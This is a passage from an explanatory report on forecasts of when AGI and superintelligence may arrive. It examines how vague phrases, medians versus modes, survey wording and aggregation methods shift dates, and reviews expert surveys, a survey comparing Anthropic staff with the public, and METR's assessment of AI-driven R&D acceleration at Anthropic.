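Other forecasts by the lead author of *AI 2027* also leave room for a long wait, though a date as late as 2195 may seem odd for him. At the end of December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's account of its new model, he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. At a threshold of 5%, these figures allow both "within a year" and "not for a quarter of a century".

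The 6% figure is consistent with the 2195 date because AGI is an easier milestone than superintelligence. If both figures describe the same view, he must see at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 but superintelligence still hasn't arrived by 2195. Progress would have to stall between the two milestones, as it does in some of the team's simulations.

Ord thinks a good policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI would reply that he has no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considers this a fairly good summary, although it understates what the forecast contains.

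Some disagreements about dates may come from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. Ord agrees with those worried about AI that it could transform the world in just a few years, and with more cautious people that it will more likely take 10 to 20.

*Boundary effect*, a psychology paper on prediction intervals, notes that wide ranges may tell people less when a forecaster issues them but look better afterwards, because they cover so many outcomes. An interval from 2027 to 2195 isn't much use to someone deciding what to study. It will also be very hard to prove wrong, so Kokotajlo would deserve little credit if superintelligence arrived within it.

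### What counts as soon

The baseline for "relatively soon" has changed a lot in the last ten years. In 2016, an 8,500-word essay defended the claim that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now give dates between three and twenty years away.

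As Ord summarises her essay, people with short timelines used to expect human-level AI in perhaps 10 to 20 years, and argued that preparations should start early because they might take a long time. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would come in the next 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Now people with short timelines expect it within about five years, and many people with long timelines expect it in 10 or 20. A forecast of 15 years, which used to count as short, would now count as long.

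Part of this is a real change of opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period. But the labels make the remaining disagreement look the same as before. A reader who learns that a well-known sceptic "still has long timelines" could easily imagine 2080 when the sceptic means 2040. Some people still expect human-level AI much later than Toner's range, or never.

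The period used for comparison can matter as much as the probability. A 25-year-old might count anything with a 50% chance of arriving before her retirement in 2066 as soon. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation meets that standard, and so does the late-2050s date implied by the median answers on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If she counts only the next two years, both dates are far too late.

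### Phrases and the years behind them

Public statements differ in how much they leave readers to guess about timing. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. On timing, it says only that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In November, the military news site Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline about superintelligence arriving "as soon as next year". The table compares these with other well-known phrases.

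| Phrase | Milestone | Years it implies | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024: "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | March 2030 for 2,000 days, December 2032 for 3,000, September 2035 for 4,000 | None |
| Amodei, January 2025: "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "Most likely" |
| Bostrom: cannot rule out a year or two | Superintelligence | Within two years of the remark | None, except that it isn't negligible |
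| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026: "could be close" | Automated AI research | None | None |
| Patel, November 2026: "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year" | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2027–2030 | None |
| Headline on Patel's interview with Christiano, November 2026: "could be 12 months away" | AI that can overthrow the government | By November 2027 | One in three, in the text below the headline |
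| Croxton's headline, November 2026: "as soon as next year" | Superintelligent AI | 2027 at the earliest | None |

"As soon as next year" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so it fits a forecast with a median of 2028 or 2060 equally well. Altman's "a few thousand days" can at least be turned into a range, but the range depends on how many thousands count as "a few". The difference between 2,000 and 4,000 days is five and a half years.

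*Pacing the Frontier* hedges twice, reporting only that the companies "believe" they "could" be close. This is probably sensible in a text that more than a thousand people had to accept. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who know how far their companies have got. In a personal comment beside the statement, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, went much further, writing that the leading labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. It would be a mistake to attribute his view to all 1,171 signatories.

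The Christiano headline is the easiest to interpret, because the interview page gives his probability, one in three, in its second paragraph. Anyone who thinks a one-in-three chance is enough for "could" can accept "could be 12 months away". The same forecast gives a two-in-three chance that it won't happen in those 12 months, so "probably more than 12 months away" would have been just as accurate.

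### Kokotajlo's and Erdil's odds for 2029

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates are a good test of how much a difference in probability matters. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, according to Patel's summary, puts the chance at around 20%.

A listener whose threshold for "could" is 10% will understand both Kokotajlo and Erdil to mean "it could happen before 2029", while one whose threshold is 40% will understand only Kokotajlo that way. At a threshold of 15%, the answer for Erdil depends on whether one uses Patel's figure for him or his own range of 10–20%.

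Headlines could exaggerate the difference. Teigen (2025) distinguishes positive phrases such as "a chance" or "a possibility", which draw attention to the event happening, from negative ones such as "a doubt" or "uncertainty", which remind people that it may not. A reporter could truthfully write that Erdil sees a chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029, or that he doubts there will be one by then. The first makes him sound as if he agrees with Kokotajlo, and the second as if he disagrees.

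The two men agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different. A probability of 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is odds of one to one, so a single piece of evidence four times as likely to appear if an explosion were coming as if it weren't would move Erdil from 20% to 50%.

Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on much more than that. Both think that society needs a sensible plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if it will later need a global treaty on superintelligence. They don't agree on everything, because Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Accepting that superintelligence could come soon may be enough to justify preparing for it, but people can still disagree about which preparations to make now.

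### How newspapers turned a mode into a median

Kokotajlo's forecasts also show that readers can misunderstand a forecast even when it includes numbers. In late 2025 and early 2026, several publications reported that he had moved his predicted date back. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that he had moved his forecast for autonomous AI research from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence "closer to 2034".

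The scenario *AI 2027* was set in the year Kokotajlo considered most likely when it came out, though his median was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* tried to prevent the misunderstanding with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the authors could imagine.

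Comparing his forecasts for AGI or TED-AI from April 2025 and January 2026 gives very different results depending on which figures one uses:

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |

A year without a month in the table means the middle of that year, the convention the AI Futures Project uses for its older forecasts. The first two rows are correct. The median moved further than the mode because Kokotajlo shifted more of his probability into later years while his single most likely year hardly changed. The third row mixes the median and the mode, so it describes a change he never made.

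The AI Futures Project identified this mistake in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. It also found that all four had attributed the default forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when the settings were those of Lifland, whose dates were later. Running the model once with every input at its median also doesn't necessarily produce the median date, because the inputs interact. So a jump from 2027 to 2034 can reflect differences in statistic, forecaster and milestone as well as a real change of mind.

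The newspapers were only partly to blame. Kokotajlo had written in November that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The team admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Lifland, a co-author, told AXRP in August that the team had tried to write down what it thought was "most likely", and that it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode. Journalists would have struggled to tell which was meant.

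The confusion may also come from how people use the word "likely". Official scales for probability words suggest using it only for chances above 60%. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, found that people also call the most typical value of a quantity "likely", even when its probability is low. Kokotajlo's forecast made 2028 the most likely year for TED-AI, and many people would shorten that to "it's likely in 2028", which he didn't believe.

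The forecasters soon shortened their timelines. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. People who had read only the January headlines would still have believed that these forecasters were becoming less worried about the near future.

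### Two meanings of "conservative"

A "conservative estimate" of when superintelligence will arrive can be a late date or an early one. Scientists usually call an estimate conservative if it claims no more than the evidence supports. Predicting superintelligence is a remarkable claim, so this caution leads to later dates. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he should err on the side of caution, and that for him this meant somewhat longer timelines. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's estimate of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and AI companies might run short of data.

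Someone planning for safety has the opposite concern. A conservative estimate of a bridge's load assumes more traffic than there will probably be, and a conservative plan for superintelligence assumes less time than there will probably be. Mowshowitz makes this point when he writes that a plan that presumes more time than 2027 is not a good plan. He doesn't mean that superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027.

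The scientist is looking for a year by which F(T) is high, perhaps 90%, and the planner for the year by which it first becomes too high to ignore, perhaps 10%. In early 2026, Ord gave an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of transformative AI. On that forecast, the planner's conservative date is about 2029 and the scientist's is about 2126.

The ambiguity can do harm in both directions. A minister who hears that 2050 is a "conservative" estimate may think it's safe to do nothing until the 2040s, though the speaker only meant that an earlier arrival is hard to prove. Ord expects many ministers to believe whichever date in the credible range suits them. People may also mistake a planner's 2027 for a prediction. Ord points out that most people treat a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If 2027 passes without superintelligence,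 they may stop listening to people who never said it was the most likely date.

A forecaster who states the probability and the recommendation separately can be conservative in both senses, giving early arrival a low probability and still recommending preparation for it. A Redwood Research writer gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true, but still thought society was preparing too little.

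## What surveys of experts say, and how the question moves the date

Surveys of experts have produced dates as far apart as 2033 and 2116 for something like human-level AI, and hardly any cover superintelligence. Experts do disagree, but the date also depends on when and how they were asked, and on the method used to combine hundreds of answers into one year.

### The main surveys

The oldest survey still often cited is Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's, from 2012–13. Its 170 respondents came from a Greek AI society, two conferences and a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, under Müller and Bostrom's easier-to-meet definition.

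AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much harder to meet because it covers every task. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey of 738 researchers and 2047 in the October 2023 survey of 2,778. It moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came 13 years closer in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

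The fourth round took place in 2024, so the researchers answered before almost all the progress of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety, estimated when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median estimate was 2033. Some said they gave later dates because the question included physical jobs, which in one case added one to three years.

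The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, both assuming that it comes before 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus, where anyone can make forecasts, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

| Who answered | When | What they dated | Even odds by |
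|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents | 2012–13 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 352 AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| 738 AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | AGI | 2031 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that can automate over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
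| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The safety leaders and the panel's experts answered within three months of each other, but their medians are 17 years apart, probably mainly because the two groups are made up of different people. The definitions don't obviously explain the gap. Having to include manual jobs makes the safety leaders' milestone harder to reach, but they could leave out up to a tenth of all jobs, which makes it easier.

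Everyone in the table answered before METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026 and before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that autumn. Many have probably moved their estimates earlier since then.

### Why the panel's 2050 means about 2057

The 2050 date assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Let G(T) be the chance of arrival by year T on that assumption. The overall chance is then

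F(T) = 0.8 × G(T)

For F(T) to reach 50%, G(T) has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' medians put G at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between those two values, linear interpolation puts F at 50% halfway between the years, in the middle of 2057. The real date is probably slightly earlier, because the experts' forecast gives less probability to later years, so more of the probability between 2050 and 2065 should fall in the first half of that period.

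The superforecasters also gave 80%. If their forecast spreads out in the same way as the experts', their 2047 becomes about 2054.

Multiplying the medians of separate answers gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts put the chance that AGI comes this century at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the medians gives 80% × 50% = 40%, but the experts' overall chances are 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. If the first and third experts swapped their answers to the second question, multiplying the medians would still give 40%, but the median of the overall chances would be about 48%. The right way is to multiply each expert's own answers and then take the median.

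Averaging conditional dates is also a problem in itself. An expert who gives AGI a 5% chance this century can still name a year for it, assuming it happens, and in an ordinary median her year counts as much as that of someone who is certain it will happen.

The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100, no arrival at all, and futures in which AGI exists but most panellists won't call it that.

### The 23% that wasn't a probability

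The institute made a mistake with a similar question in 2025. It had described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and asked panellists what share of the panel would pick each as the closest to reality. Although the question is vague, the institute can score the answers by polling the panel in 2030.

The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as if experts gave the scenario a 23% chance. It corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after criticism. The blogger titotal seems to have played an important part in that criticism.

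The two figures can be quite different. If p is an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't, then her answer should be

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

An expert who trusts her colleagues to judge well might set a at 90% and b at 10%. An expected share of 23% then puts p at about 16%. If she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit that progress has been rapid, she might set a at 60% and b at 5%, which makes p about 33%. She could even be certain that progress won't be rapid and still answer 23%, if she thinks nearly a quarter of the panel will exaggerate it.

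The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because the institute asked for the chance that more than half the panel will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, but of the panel's verdict.

### Five dates from the same researchers

Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their questions to see how much it mattered. They gave half the researchers fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the chance of HLMI by then. The first group's estimates reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34.

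Grace and colleagues also asked 774 of the respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since starting work in it, and extended that rate of progress into the future.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until even odds, or until human level | Date |
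|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| Progress in the respondent's own area, extended | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 | 2047 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| All occupations | 93 | 2116 |

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or be close to it. The gap was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it isn't an accident of one year's sample.

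Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before dating the automation of all labour, respondents also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date than just reading the words "every task".

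Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "full of contradictions", but wording can distort answers to other questions much more. Grace and colleagues cite work by Ezra Karger and others, who asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Those who had first seen examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates almost a million times lower.

The shift toward earlier dates therefore seems a much more reliable guide to what researchers expected than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023, under the same wording, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for all occupations from 2164 to 2116. Even the researchers asked about fixed years, who gave the later dates for HLMI in 2023, expected a shorter wait than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

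### How fitting and averaging shift the date

Grace and colleagues fitted a *gamma distribution*, which can have a long right tail, to each researcher's three answers. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly. It also always rises towards 100% eventually, so it can't include a chance that the event never happens.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 35% within 50. She hasn't given an even-odds date, so it has to be estimated from a curve fitted to her answers. Extending the straight line between her last two answers gives 80 years. But if she thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI will never arrive, she has no even-odds date. The same problem arises with anyone who gives less than 50% for the furthest year on the form.

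Analysts can also combine the curves in more than one way. Here is an invented group of three researchers:

| | Chance by 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Researcher B | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Researcher C | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 45% | 60% |

Researcher B has the middle even-odds date, 2060, so that is the group's median. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities instead, and the average here doesn't reach 50% until about 2073. It takes longer because Researcher C's very low probabilities lower the average in every year. The median would be 2060 whether C gave even odds in 2110 or never. In another group, one extreme enthusiast could raise the average and make its 50% date earlier.

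Both methods are reasonable. The median date describes a typical researcher, while the average treats every researcher as equally likely to be right, which may be more useful to someone making her own forecast. Readers usually can't tell from a headline like "experts expect AI by 2047" which method produced the date.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey, pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations because he thinks they concern much the same thing. This moves the even-odds date from 2047, the figure most people quote, to somewhere between then and 2116. Pooling seems fairer than quoting 2047 alone, because there is no good reason to ignore the researchers who happened to be asked about occupations. However, the two groups may have imagined different events, in which case the pooled date is not an estimate for either one.

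He also shows the range that covers the middle half of researchers, whereas earlier charts showed a random selection of individual curves. On the pooled answers, the middle half of the even-odds dates runs from about 2045 to some time after 2120. About a quarter of researchers gave dates before 2045 and another quarter gave dates more than 75 years later, so no single year represents the group very well.

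The panel's experts disagree almost as much about narrower questions. In 2025, the year before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, a quarter of them gave it an 81% chance of doing so by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Every date so far is for something easier than superintelligence, or at least different from it. Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists, and to say how likely it was that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty.

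AI Impacts has asked a similar question about AI that is "vastly better than humans" in all professions. In 2023, researchers' median estimates were a 10% chance of such AI within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a 60% chance within thirty. The thirty-year figure was only slightly lower in 2016, at 50%.

These answers imply rough dates. If the chance rises in a straight line from 10% after two years to 60% after thirty, it passes 50% after about 24 years. Adding that to 2047 gives 2071. For Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the same method gives a gap of 19 years and a date of 2059.

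Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much shorter gap. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years, and an Automated Coder is a much easier milestone than HLMI. The 2026 panel, whose date for AGI was 2057, wasn't asked how long the gap would be. Adding three years to that date would put superintelligence in 2060, and adding the researchers' 24 years would put it in 2081.

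Adding a gap to a date also assumes that the gap doesn't depend on the date, which may be false. If AGI comes early because AI is speeding up its own development, superintelligence should follow quickly, whereas a late AGI might mean that progress is hard at every stage. Adding medians also tends to give a date that is too early when both forecasts have long right tails, because a delay in either AGI or the step from AGI to superintelligence delays the result.

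The sum also assumes that human-level AI comes first, which isn't certain if that means HLMI. Superintelligence only requires AI to be much better than the best humans at cognitive tasks, whereas HLMI also requires it to do physical work such as wiring a house. If robotics turns out to be the hard part, superintelligence could arrive years before HLMI, and the researchers' date of 2047 would be too late for superintelligence.

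Researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, so their views on it don't settle when superintelligence might arrive. AI Impacts asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% of researchers thought this argument was likely or quite likely to be right, while 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer in 2023 was "about even". Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher doesn't expect an intelligence explosion but takes the possibility seriously.

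The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the top level, which Silver illustrates with the rise of humans. A superintelligence that had been around for a while would presumably belong in the top level, so most of these experts don't seem to expect one by the mid-2030s. But because the question is about impact, an expert who expected superintelligence in 2039, or who agreed with Narayanan that society will take decades to adapt, could also give the top level a very low chance.

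Among panel members who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level after the institute's first survey in summer 2025, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

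The low response rate could skew the results a lot. If the 15% who answered give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and the 85% who didn't would have given it 30%, the average for the whole field would be 33%, and its even-odds date would be much later than 2047. Nobody knows what the others think, and a large sample only makes the estimate more precise for people who answer surveys.

To reduce the risk of a skewed sample, Grace and colleagues paid respondents and said little about the subject before people decided whether to take part. Most of the groups they checked responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so the survey can't have attracted mostly people obsessed with the subject. A low response rate is also normal for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. In its FAQ, AI Impacts argues that critics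 have underestimated how robust the method is, partly because the team described the 2022 survey too briefly.

These are good reasons to doubt that the bias is extreme, but they don't rule out a moderate one. The invitation list may also be biased, since people who think AI has little future are less likely to make a career of it. Sarma and colleagues mention this as a reason surveys may include too many optimists.

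The selection is much stronger among the 59 safety leaders. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career trying to prevent AI from causing human extinction, and is unlikely to be invited to a summit on the subject. The leaders' even-odds dates all fell between 2027 and 2045, a narrower range than the middle half of the AI researchers' dates. They may agree because they know more, or because they talk to each other and read the same things. Within the group, people with earlier dates gave only slightly higher estimates of the risk (the correlation was −0.25), so their dates explain little of the difference in how worried they are.

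Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skills. A researcher who works on image recognition may have no special insight into chip supply, investment or robotics, all of which affect when machines could do every job. Superforecasters have shown forecasting skill, but mostly on near-term political and economic questions. They underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts did, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

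The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this by asking experts and superforecasters the same questions. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive were within three years of each other. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring because the two groups didn't reach their answers independently. They read the same news, and many of them probably know the same earlier forecasts.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for a lot of work on AI risk, helped fund both the panel and AI Impacts' survey. But the panel is hard to dismiss as a project of believers. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists Narayanan among the people involved, along with Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments produced the first superforecasters.

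### Anthropic's staff and the American public

People can also agree about what AI does today and still expect very different things from it. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional.

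The staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about theirs.

Some of the gap comes from the survey's design. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The public sample also came from an opt-in online panel, which left out adults who don't use the internet.

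The gap in answers about work is partly due to respondents having different jobs. An Anthropic programmer and a nurse can have the same view of AI and give very different answers about how much of their own work it will do. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because it concerns the same achievement for everyone, and the gap there is still 52 percentage points.

Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the economy. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and to a similar degree.

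That explanation is plausible, but there are others. People who expected AI to advance quickly were more likely to apply to Anthropic, and its employees have reasons to hope that the company's products will be extraordinary. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again a year or two later.

The public may also be starting to expect advanced AI sooner. In late September, the polling company Morning Consult asked another 7,613 American adults the same questions. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, although most other answers had hardly changed.

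## Whether faster AI research points to superintelligence

Anthropic's employees expect far more from AI than the public does, and many say it already makes them several times faster at their own work. People who expect superintelligence before 2030 see that speed-up as the start of an intelligence explosion. Their view combines the claim that AI is now speeding up AI research a lot with the claim that once AI takes over AI research, it will soon surpass experts at everything else. The first claim could be true without the second, and nearly all the new evidence from 2026 is about the first.

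CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes a disagreement that predates that evidence. Some observers thought that fully automated AI research was on its way, while others saw only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most important measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company for the eleven weeks ending on 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free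 use of Anthropic's models. However, it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have needed nearly two years to make the progress it now makes in one.

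The result depends quite a lot on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress was steady apart from a single jump with the release of Mythos, though he accepts that someone looking only at public models could see it that way.

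The AI Futures Project used an overall estimate, based on these figures, that the pace is about twice what it was and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the 80% applies to the current acceleration, since other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers had seen "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

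#### What Anthropic kept back

METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

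Readers can therefore examine the 1.9x figure but not the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the public evidence, since METR saw both and still settled on about 2x. But METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to want a second opinion.

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In the risk report it published in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

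A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace and AI could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

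### How 2x becomes 1.7x

The 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI alone is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The other causes then contribute 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2. A simpler method is to take 80% of the added speed. That gives 1.8x for METR's rounded estimate of 2x, or 1.72x for the measured 1.9x. The published 1.7x is compatible with either method, and the choice between them makes little difference.

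METR's two uncertain inputs make much more difference. The table uses the logarithmic method.

| Anthropic's overall pace | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.14x |
| 1.4x | 1.31x | 1.18x |
| 2x | 1.74x | 1.41x |
| 3x | 2.41x | 1.73x |

If AI is responsible for only half the speedup, overall progress would have to be three times as fast as before to justify the 1.7x. Any argument for a figure below 80% is therefore also an argument against the AI Futures Project's November dates.

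### How much faster the researchers must be working

For AI to double the pace of progress, it would have to make researchers work much more than twice as fast, because they also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offered a simple model of this in April 2026. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines *serial labour acceleration* as how much faster all the staff would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. This measure is demanding, because a programmer who finishes last week's tasks four times as fast with AI doesn't necessarily speed up the company fourfold. She may have spent part of the week on low-value tasks that she wouldn't have attempted without AI.

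If L is the labour acceleration and C is the computing available for experiments compared with its usual trend, then

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

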